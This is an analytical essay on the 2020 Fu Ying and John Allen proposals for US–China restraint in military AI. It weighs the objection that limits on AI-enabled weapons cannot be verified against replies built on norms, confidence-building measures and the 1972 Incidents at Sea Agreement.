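# Fu Ying and John Allen on US–China Restraint in Military AI, and the Objection That It Cannot Be Verified

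## What Fu Ying and John Allen proposed in 2020

On 17 December 2020, the magazine Noema published a pair of essays on military artificial intelligence, one by Fu Ying and one by John Allen. Fu, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Allen, a retired four-star US Marine general who had commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, was president of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) reported on 15 months of unofficial talks and urged their countries to develop common norms on AI-enabled weapons while there was still time. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for functions such as finding, choosing or striking targets, with or without a human decision at each step.

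The talks were a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials met to test ideas without committing any government to their conclusions. David Edelman, an MIT researcher who has taken part on the American side, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this format lets participants explore where policies might overlap while governments keep total deniability about the outcome.

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, which may influence states even without a treaty or inspectors. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites an expert panel that described verification as collecting and analysing information to judge compliance. Confidence-building measures are less demanding steps, such as hotlines, notifications and exchanges of doctrine, meant to reduce misunderstanding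 rather than limit weapons. Puscas (2024) recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that the term entered diplomatic language after 35 states agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to share information about major military activities.

### The three meetings

The idea came from the American side. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled in Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that Brookings approached Fu in July 2019 after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, told the same audience that the worry was an arms race. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, had persuaded many people that AI was improving very fast. The two countries had little trust in each other and hardly any channels for explaining what they were building or why.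 Meserole also said that norms on nuclear non-proliferation began between two powers and then spread to others, so the two leading AI powers looked like the right place to begin.

The teams met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the city's annual security conference. The pandemic moved the third meeting online. CISS (2020) dated it to 26–27 October in a notice that appeared on 30 October. (A CISS page from a year later gives 31 October, which cannot be right.)

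Fu and Allen name CISS, Brookings, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as organisers. The experts worked in two teams, one under CISS and one under Brookings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes Berggruen and Minderoo as funders. Berggruen also publishes Noema, the magazine where the essays appeared. Noema's editor, Nathan Gardels, disclosed the sponsorship in a companion note.

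Both sides agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential until the essays came out. Meserole thought privacy reduced the pressure, and Brookings later said that discretion might also help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. The secrecy was incomplete because the CISS notice of 30 October had already listed the topics and several points of general agreement.

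Each team circulated memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most valuable were those on how AI systems fail. If each side believes the other has not noticed the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners on safety and rush their systems into service. A memo from the other team describing the same failure modes weakens the domestic case for doing so.

### Fu's essay: rules for weapons that are coming anyway

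Fu begins with the blanket ban that some experts want on weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously, because they believe such weapons should not hold power over human life. She does not dispute the moral argument, but she thinks a total ban is unrealistic because a global consensus will be hard to reach and any negotiation will drag on, while at the current rate of AI development militarization is "all but inevitable". She returned to this point the next day in a speech at Tsinghua, which Zheng reported in *China-US relations* for the South China Morning Post. She concludes that governments would do better to hold AI-enabled weapons to existing international law and work together on preventing risks.

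Fu's forecast about a ban has held up so far. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that in 2026 UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was still urging pragmatic dialogue because a major global convention remained unlikely in the short term. Fu's argument for giving up on a ban because military use of AI is inevitable is weaker. Armies may well adopt AI for many purposes and still accept a ban on one class of weapon, and Fu does not say which governments would refuse one.

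In her essay, Fu argues that military AI needs rules because of its technical hazards. AI's inherent defects may make it hard for an attacker to confine a strike to its target, she writes, and excessive damage to civilians could widen a conflict. She also doubts that existing technology can reliably tell military from civilian targets.

Data is another source of danger. Machine learning needs a great deal of it, and nobody can yet keep all bias out of algorithms and training sets. Another country might also deliberately contaminate the data, so that a reconnaissance system gives commanders false information and they deploy forces based on it.

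Fu calls collaboration between people and machines the "ultimate challenge". She argues that none of the main approaches to AI reproduces human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values. On a battlefield, where people and machines have to act together, a machine's lack of common sense and the difficulty of interpreting its output could turn an incident into an international crisis.

Fu's requirements follow from these worries. She starts with the UN Charter, which allows a state to use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence, and adds that force used in self-defence must be proportionate to the attack. She also says states should bear legal responsibility for military actions involving AI. She wants norms for every stage of handling data, from collection to monitoring. Training data should be lawfully obtained, large enough in quantity and accurately labelled,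 and its users should watch for tampering. She wants human commanders to keep the initiative because a weapons platform can hardly judge which attacks are necessary and proportionate. She therefore says governments need to set a threshold for human involvement, but she does not suggest one.

Fu's broadest demand by far is that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". She also claims that no present approach to AI captures responsibility, so this would seem to outlaw every existing decision-support system. She probably means something narrower, but she does not define it in the essay.

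The essay's most specific idea came from the Chinese team, which proposed grading weapons by their degree of autonomy. Fu gives five levels as an example: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The labels resemble those carmakers use for self-driving vehicles. She suggests that a common scale would make it easier to identify the human role in each kind of system and to manage the weapons accordingly. She does not define the levels or say which of them a state should forgo, so the scale does not itself set a limit, though two governments could use it to write one.

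Fu ends by asking for official discussions on norms and regimes, along with policy dialogue and the exchange and translation of documents. As signs of Chinese goodwill, she cites three steps that, as she describes them, did not deal with weapons: President Xi Jinping's call at the G20 for a meeting on AI, Foreign Minister Wang Yi's initiative on data security, and a 2018 white paper on AI standards.

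### Allen's essay: agree before deployment

Allen begins by noting that Washington and Beijing had no sustained official dialogue on AI and national security, and that direct communication had broken down on other issues too. He describes the result as a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe and arm in turn. He reports that both teams valued the talks mainly as a way to understand how the other side makes decisions about AI-enabled weapons, and secondarily as a way to develop common norms, "if possible".

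He sets out the four topics of the dialogue as questions:

- Off-limits targets: should states bar AI-enabled weapons from attacking particular targets, or keep them out of whole areas as "AI-free zones"?
- Proportionality and human oversight: how can states avoid unintended escalation by applying the principle of proportionality and involving people in decisions?
- Off-limits data: should there be limits on the data that states use to train these weapons, and agreements against corrupting each other's data so that a system mistakes civilian targets for military ones?
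- International norm-building: what part, if any, should the United States and China play in building norms and reducing risk?

Human oversight means a person's real ability to approve, supervise or stop what a weapon system does. Fu and Allen use proportionality in different legal senses. Fu means that a state's response to an attack must match the attack in scale. Allen pairs proportionality with distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and in that context it forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain.

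According to Allen, both teams affirmed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with customary and international law, which would require training for developers and operators and make both responsible for following it. They also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", particularly given their technical limitations, and that the two sides should keep talking. Allen adds that these are the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

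Both teams also wanted more testing and more research into "explainable AI", whose workings people can follow, because machine-learning systems often fail in ways that nobody expected or fully understands. They shared worries about civilian casualties, about non-state actors getting hold of the weapons, and about speed. Allen had already written about speed in a July 2020 article on "hyperwar" with Darrell West. According to the summary by Zhu (2021) in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a CISS report, they argued that military AI leaves almost no time for decisions, so a confrontation in the South China Sea could run out of control. In the article's title, they also urged America to bring AI into the fight "to win", with caution, so Allen wanted rules for weapons that he expected his own country to build.

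Allen's main argument is about timing. He writes that AI is still under development, and that most AI-enabled weapons are immature and not yet in wide use. Once armed forces deploy a technology and write it into their plans and doctrine, support for restraint becomes harder to find, because restraint then means giving up an expensive capability that commanders count on. Meanwhile, the security dilemma pushes each side to offset the other's advances. He contrasts this with cyber weapons, which were seriously debated only after states and others had built a global network and learned to exploit it.

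Fu shared this view, although in her Noema essay she wrote only of an "important window of opportunity". According to CISS (2020), she said at the launch of the project's findings on 18 December that consensus on governing nuclear weapons had come too late and that cybersecurity had lacked early governance. A year earlier, in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, Fu (2019) had asked whether the world needed "bigger crises" before China and the United States found the right path, just as the Americans and Soviets had gone through many crises before settling on self-restraint.

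Fu and Allen are right that governments lose less by giving up a weapon before it is deployed. But neither addresses the fact that governments also know least about a weapon's value at that stage, so a general may be reluctant to sign it away. Their factual premise is also dated. In January 2025, Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, told the Brookings webinar that the harm AI could do was on full display in Gaza and Ukraine.

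### What the teams agreed and what they only discussed

The two essays differ in emphasis more than in aim. Fu writes mainly about what the law requires, what data must be like, and what commanders must control themselves. She also says that China "is ready to work with the U.S." Allen focuses more on how two rivals misread each other, and he makes no comparable offer on Washington's behalf. Most of the specific proposals are in Fu's essay, and she credits some of them to the Chinese side alone.

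The essays establish firm US–China agreement only on Allen's three points and on concerns about technical failure. Fu adds that both sides agreed on the need for military restraint, a principle not tied to any particular weapon. The Chinese side proposed the five-level scale, and at the December launch Chinese experts proposed a "traffic light" rule for data collection that would confine AI-enabled weapons to fully identified military targets. Neither author reports that the Americans accepted either proposal. The essays record questions about off-limits targets and geographic zones, but no answers. Fu did not describe the project as building a norm against attacks on nuclear power plants and large dams until a much later article, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*.

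Other accounts from 2020 make the agreement sound stronger. According to the October notice from CISS, participants agreed that there should "always be human supervision" throughout autonomous decision-making by AI, and Gardels, in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, wrote of ensuring that human commanders are "always in the loop". Allen wrote "appropriate" instead, which leaves each military to decide how much supervision a given weapon needs. The notice also recorded general agreement on setting up a crisis-management mechanism for AI, which neither essay mentions.

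Neither Fu nor Allen discusses verification. They propose no inspections or other way for Beijing to learn whether an American weapon operates under human control, or for Washington to learn the same about a Chinese one. The testing that Allen wants would show whether a system works as its makers intend, which is different from proving to a rival that it obeys a rule. He cites the Cold War as a warning about brinkmanship and the stockpiles it produced, but does not mention the inspections that later helped to limit them. Fu and Allen call for norms, official talks and confidence-building measures, all of which the two governments could adopt without letting anyone look inside a weapon.

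## Why critics say military AI cannot be verified like nuclear weapons

Both teams behind the Noema essays affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should stay under human oversight, but each government would have to take the other's word for it. Critics of limits on military AI think that no government should. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. A state that breaks a limit on AI-enabled weapons while its rival keeps it gains a military advantage.
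2. A limit is therefore safe to accept only if each side can detect a serious violation early enough to respond.
3. Whether a weapon obeys the limit (by waiting for a person to approve an attack, for example) depends on software that outsiders cannot see and that its owner can change after an inspection.
4. Access deep enough to settle the matter would also expose military secrets, so no state will grant it.
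5. A state that keeps such a limit therefore risks exploitation by one that does not, and should not accept it.

The second premise comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes his test that a militarily significant violation must be detected "in time to respond effectively", so that the cheater does not benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes much the same standard in past US practice. Under this test, small violations are tolerable, and so are larger ones if there is time to respond.

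### What nuclear inspectors check

Nuclear treaties mostly limit physical things that are hard to make and hard to hide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how compliance is verified. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and international inspectors take measurements to check that none is missing. Both materials are rare and radioactive, and obtaining them is the hardest step in building a bomb. For test bans, about 300 sensor stations detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces.

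The third kind, between Washington and Moscow, limited missiles and warheads. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 delivery platforms (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). The early treaties relied largely on satellites for verification. Later ones added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections to confirm what each side had declared.

According to Baker, the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, although few states are known to have seriously tried to cheat them. Weaker earlier systems did fail. International inspectors focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

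Even physical objects could be hard to tell apart. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose range was too long for the treaty to cover. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the US inspection agency's official history, reports that the two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The plant at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 was still assembling the SS-25.

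The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live at the plant and watch its gates day and night, though they could not go inside. They weighed and measured the railcars and scanned the missiles in their canisters. They could look for differences such as the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

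At missile bases, the inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that they compared each reading with a benchmark from known missiles. If the two differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, regardless of the readings.

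Nuclear verification also led to disputes. According to FAS, Soviet officials sent missiles out of Votkinsk in March 1990 without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the US secretary of state lodged a formal protest. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant agreeing on procedures before the scanning could begin. They disagreed about how to use the scanner, but it could provide the information inspectors needed.

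### What changes with software

For example, two drones of the same model could have identical airframes, sensors, chips and missiles, but one waits for a human operator to approve each strike while the other chooses a target and fires without approval. They would be at different levels on the Chinese team's five-level autonomy scale, yet an inspector who weighed, measured and X-rayed both would find no difference.

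Suppose the inspector is then allowed to read the first drone's software and confirms that the drone needs human approval. That night, the owner installs an update that removes the requirement. The first drone now works like the second, and the owner can copy the update to the rest of the fleet. If the inspector asks to come back, the owner can reinstall the old version.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that inspections "only offer certainty in the very short term" because an owner can change the code immediately afterwards. He adds that even very good engineers cannot decipher the software machine learning produces, so reading it may not reveal what the weapon will do.

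The speed of the change is probably harder to deal with than its invisibility. To break out of a missile treaty, a state has to build missiles, which takes long enough for a rival to notice and react. But a state could require human approval for years, then install an update removing that requirement on the eve of a war. Even a perfect detector might give the other side only minutes of warning, which is not much help under Nitze's test.

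But that test applies only to violations that matter militarily, and critics tend to assume that violations would matter rather than show it. Removing the operator may bring a large advantage where events move too fast for a person, or where jamming cuts the link to the drone. It may bring almost none against a fixed target that the operator has had all day to study.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a more general explanation of why some technologies escape arms control. They look at two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, and therefore how much else an inspector might learn along the way. They assessed 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era and found this pattern:

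| | Narrow use (low integration) | Wide use (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states needed intrusive inspections and could accept them | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

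Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" and predict that military AI will fall into it. They argue that only a system's source code could indicate what the system is for, and that states will not show that code because so many other weapons and products use the same methods.

This forecast is based on older technologies, and it fits some limits on AI better than others. Both drones in the illustration are openly military, so civilian look-alikes would hardly matter to an inspector checking for human oversight, who would have to tell a permitted weapon from a forbidden one. Look-alikes would matter much more under a cap on how much AI an army may have. Integration is a problem in either case, because the software that guides one drone may share code with many other weapons.

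### Why states refuse access

A state could, in principle, remove all doubt by opening everything to its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do so, using a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, W is what the cheater can expect once armed, V is what it gets if the agreement collapses, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the penalty. S is the benefit of having an agreement, which the other state can use to reward compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. The other state discovers cheating when the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or when the arming fails but intelligence spots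 it, which happens with probability τ.

Inspections raise τ and so make cheating less attractive. But inspectors also learn where bases are and how weakly they may be defended, which would help the inspecting state in a war. If inspectors learn too much, that state may do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it knows. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, no amount of inspection satisfies both sides.

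The numbers are worse for software, because an update like the one in the drone example costs almost nothing, nearly always works and leaves little for foreign intelligence to notice. The model also assumes that new arms become known as soon as they exist, because their owner gains bargaining power by showing them. But a state that had removed the need for human approval from its drones might prefer to keep that secret until a war, which would remove most of the penalty.

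The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly strong. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime anywhere", but Washington later decided it could not accept its own proposal.

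The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators found a way to reduce the trade-off. They restricted access and designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

No comparable instrument exists that could reveal whether a drone needs human approval without revealing anything else about it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw the same contrast in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They write that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent. In their view, research that tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal parts has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

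### Who has pressed the objection

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in 2021. One chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, calls arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and opposes a global ban. A draft of the report said commitments from states such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", according to Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*.

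The commission did not think the technical problem was permanent. It wanted the Defense and Energy departments to develop ways to show other countries that a weapon works as intended, without revealing sensitive operational details. It also supported a pledge that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, though it accepted that nobody could verify the pledge.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go much further. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". One AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design a protein that evening, they point out, and an inspector counting equipment would see no change. They also claim that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, whereas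 American law would hold the United States to its promises. (A note at the end discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the passage on verification, with editing by the authors.)

Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements as evidence of its intentions, along with the treaty violations of interwar Germany and the Soviet Union. The German case does not support their point about verification. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. Coe and Vaynman also found that intrusive Allied supervision worked in Germany until the Allies withdrew it. Failure to act on known violations is a problem for any arms treaty, not just one on AI.

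No critic seems to have responded to the Noema essays by name. Dodge and Hochberg mainly criticize the idea of controlling AI as a whole, including chips and general-purpose models, while Fu and Allen wanted rules on how armed forces use AI in weapons. The commission comes closest in a footnote, where it notes that Chinese experts joined several Track II dialogues on military AI and interprets this as a possible sign that Beijing wanted formal talks.

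### Partial checks

Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors do not need to see all of a weapon's software. The usual objection is that any part they have not read might hide an AI that controls the trigger. He replies that only some of a drone's subsystems are involved in firing. Its owner could let inspectors examine the subsystem that releases weapons, which he calls a "verification zone", and keep the rest closed in "quarantine zones".

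The inspector would assume that AI runs everything in the closed parts and trace where the weapon-release subsystem gets its orders. The drone would pass only if every order to fire had to come from a human operator through an open channel. A small piece of software between the closed and open parts could let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block any command from it to fire.

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a cryptographic hash of the approved code so that they can detect later changes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the code. Any change to the code produces a completely different hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the code from the hash. A device on the drone could broadcast the current hash to the other side. A sensor could also monitor the electromagnetic emissions that electronics give off as they process code. In related research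 funded by the Pentagon's research agency, this method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time.

These ideas weaken the claim that inspectors can learn nothing without full access, but they are still some way from a working system. Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of many current weapons are too interconnected to separate easily, and that more openness brings more risk of hacking. He also suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a rough first check, but small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors.

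Other difficulties follow from how armies work. A hash shows that code has changed, but not whether the change broke a rule, so every routine update would require another inspection. Few commanders would let their drones broadcast to an enemy in wartime, when the check would matter most. Tracing an order to an operator's console does not prove that the operator had enough time and information to judge the target, which meaningful human oversight requires.

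Baker is more optimistic about verifying rules on AI training, which is a different activity. He argues that with enough preparation, this would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. He means training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips with built-in checking mechanisms. Governments would first have to develop inspection methods that protect secrets, and then set up an incomplete system that they could strengthen later, as they did with nuclear inspections.

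One of Baker's sample rules would require developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. Inspectors might be able to confirm that such training took place, but this would not tell them whether a finished drone needs human permission to fire.

Fujimoto and Benz propose that rival states agree on which parts of a military AI system to share for inspection, such as its code, training data or logs. They would also monitor computing power, but only when it is used for military AI, to spare civilian research. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. Their plan would need a way to tell military computing from civilian computing, which Vaynman and Volpe expect to be the difficult part. Fujimoto and Benz concede that persuading every leading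 military power to accept such openness looks insurmountable at present, and they cite New START's expiry in February 2026 as a sign of the political climate.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better verification tools can reduce the room for agreement. His hypothetical example concerns the training of frontier AI models, not weapons. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and to let monitors check their records of chip use.

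The software that finds a hidden training run in those records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better software might extract still more from the same records years later. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the other country can then use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes the first state's fear worse.

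Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that monitors can separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what they took. The neutron detectors at Soviet missile bases came close to this. Daley writes that whether anyone can do it for AI computing against a hostile state "remains conjecture", and he expects filterability to slow the cycle but not end it.

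His argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and historical analogy rather than on a case of AI monitoring that failed in this way. He does not extend it to weapons, where the cycle could well be worse. Targeting software is harder to see than a large data centre and its power supply, and an army is likely to guard it more closely than a company guards its records of chip use.

Daley also doubts that technology alone can settle how much proof is enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much of that doubt a government could accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the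 kind that would have needed inspectors.

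## The reply that norms and confidence-building do not need inspectors

Defenders of the 2020 proposal can accept most of what critics say about software and still reject their conclusion. The verification objection applies to a treaty whose value depends on catching cheats, such as a cap on autonomous drones. The Noema essays mainly proposed talks, norms and confidence-building measures. A government that answers a hotline or explains its doctrine gives up no weapons, so it loses little if the other side is insincere.

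But Fu and Allen also wanted some actual limits. Allen wrote of "boundaries around acceptable uses" of new technologies, and Fu wanted states to prohibit certain decision-support systems. Whether such limits need inspectors depends on how much a rival can observe on its own.

### What an outsider could observe

The four topics of the dialogue differ a great deal in this respect:

| Topic | What a rival could observe | What would stay hidden |
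|---|---|---|
| Off-limits targets and zones | Damage to a protected site, or an uncrewed ship in a closed zone | Whether AI or a person chose the target or steered the ship |
| Proportionality and human oversight | The scale of the damage | Whether a person had the time and information to stop the attack |
| Off-limits data | Sometimes, signs of tampering with its own data | What the other side trained its weapons on, and often who did the tampering |
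| International norm-building | Whether the other side turns up, and what it promises | Whether its armed forces act on the promise |

A Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their strikes on the country. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation into the likely cause, which found that Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses, had processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Everyone could see the destruction, but it was unclear how carefully anyone had checked the target before the launch.

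The wording of a rule can make it easier to check. If a rule forbids only AI-directed attacks on nuclear power stations, a state that bombs one can say that an officer picked the target. A rule against attacking the stations by any means removes that excuse. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggest that states worried about swarms of drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, because nobody can tell the "smart" ones from the "dumb" ones by looking. Armies would then also lose weapons that nobody objected to.

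No such rewording helps with human oversight, which concerns what happens inside the weapon and the command post. This is a problem for the defenders because human oversight is the most specific requirement for weapons that both teams affirmed.

### Horowitz and Scharre's case

Less than a month after the Noema essays, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made a detailed case for confidence-building in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Horowitz is a political scientist, and Scharre is a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of its policy on autonomous weapons. Their report starts from rivals' shared interest in avoiding a war that neither chose.

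Autonomous weapons could make such a war more likely. Unlike a human captain, who can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", a machine follows its programming even when it no longer suits the situation. If the machine fires, the other side cannot tell whether the government that deployed it intended the attack. If it has lost radio contact, its owner may be unable to call it back after a ceasefire. Fear of falling behind may also lead both sides to cut their testing short.

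Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what it can do. This needs no inspectors, but if it works, a rival learns to test its weapons properly, which makes them more effective. A state would have to decide whether it would rather face an enemy with reliable or unreliable weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" deals more directly with verification. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, and could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre accept that outsiders cannot inspect an autonomous system's programming, but say its behaviour would be "observable, even if its code is not". If an uncrewed ship cuts across a destroyer's bow, the destroyer's crew can see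 that it has broken the rule without inspecting its software.

Ideally, the rules would also be self-enforcing, so that a state that broke them would hurt itself. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Similarly, each country could announce that its uncrewed ships will fire only if someone fires at them. A rival that wants to avoid a battle then has good reason to hold its fire.

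Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. This would give the Chinese team's five-level scale a practical use, but a marking is only a claim by the owner. Horowitz and Scharre warn that the level of autonomy is unclear in systems with several modes, and that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal.

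### How the 1972 agreement worked

The model for their proposal is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow signed in May 1972. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships had bumped one another, and both navies' ships and aircraft had made threatening moves. As FAS summarises it, the agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use recognised signals when manoeuvring close by, and not to simulate attacks or shine lights on a ship's bridge. Each navy would give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, pass complaints through naval attachés and meet the other once a year to review what had happened. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their weapons.

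Nobody needed inspectors, because the crew affected by each violation saw it happen. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days, followed by two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

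John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The privacy of the reviews also helped. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish the pilot.

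Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, explain why each side had reason to comply. Both feared that a collision between large fleets could escalate, possibly to nuclear war. Both also ran spy ships and patrol aircraft that the other could harass, so each protected its own crews by leaving the other's alone. Relations between the two governments were also improving at the time. Moscow had other worries, including inexperienced captains far from home and a merchant fleet its navy could not protect.

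It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the agreement. Lehman reported in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But they had also dropped in late 1968 and 1969, before the agreement, and then risen again. The rules probably helped two navies that already wanted fewer accidents.

### The same rules between the United States and China

Washington and Beijing have tried something similar. They set up annual naval consultations in 1998. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the fighter's pilot died, and the two militaries broke off contact for more than a year. In 2014 they agreed rules for encounters at sea, borrowing some of the language of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, but dangerous encounters continued.

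Redden and Saunders argue that the rules were adequate and that China sometimes chose to ignore them. Beijing regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as illegal and threatening, so it used the risk of an accident to discourage these missions. Both sides could see what was happening, but they did not share a wish to prevent it. This is a serious problem for an autonomous incidents agreement, since an uncrewed ship would let a state take such risks without endangering a crew. Redden and Saunders expected China's interests to move closer to America's over 10 to 15 years, as its navy began to operate further from home, but eleven years later the Naval Institute article still described repeated confrontations.

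An incidents agreement would also leave out the part of military AI that most worries people. No one can see an operator decide whether to approve a target in the way that crews at sea can see each other's ships. Lamberth and Scharre add that software updates are a problem for rules about behaviour too, so years of good conduct in peacetime may be a poor guide to conduct on the first day of a war.

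### Xiao Qian on cooperating despite distrust

Xiao, who had spoken about the dialogue's origins at Brookings' webinar, wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) after the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI. She describes a worsening relationship, with sanctions threats, export controls and suspicion of each other's models. She wants the talks to manage shared risks and prevent avoidable crises, but does not expect them to end the competition.

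Her main worry about escalation is close to Horowitz and Scharre's. A false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and a government might have little time to find out whether it was one. She therefore proposes that agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

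A contact point is easy to set up and requires little trust between the two sides. But a caller who says "that was a malfunction" may be lying, and the listener has no quick way to check. A contact point also works only if the other side answers. The Naval Institute article notes that Beijing has repeatedly cut military contacts during disputes, usually over Taiwan, whereas the American and Soviet navies kept meeting through the worst years of the 1980s.

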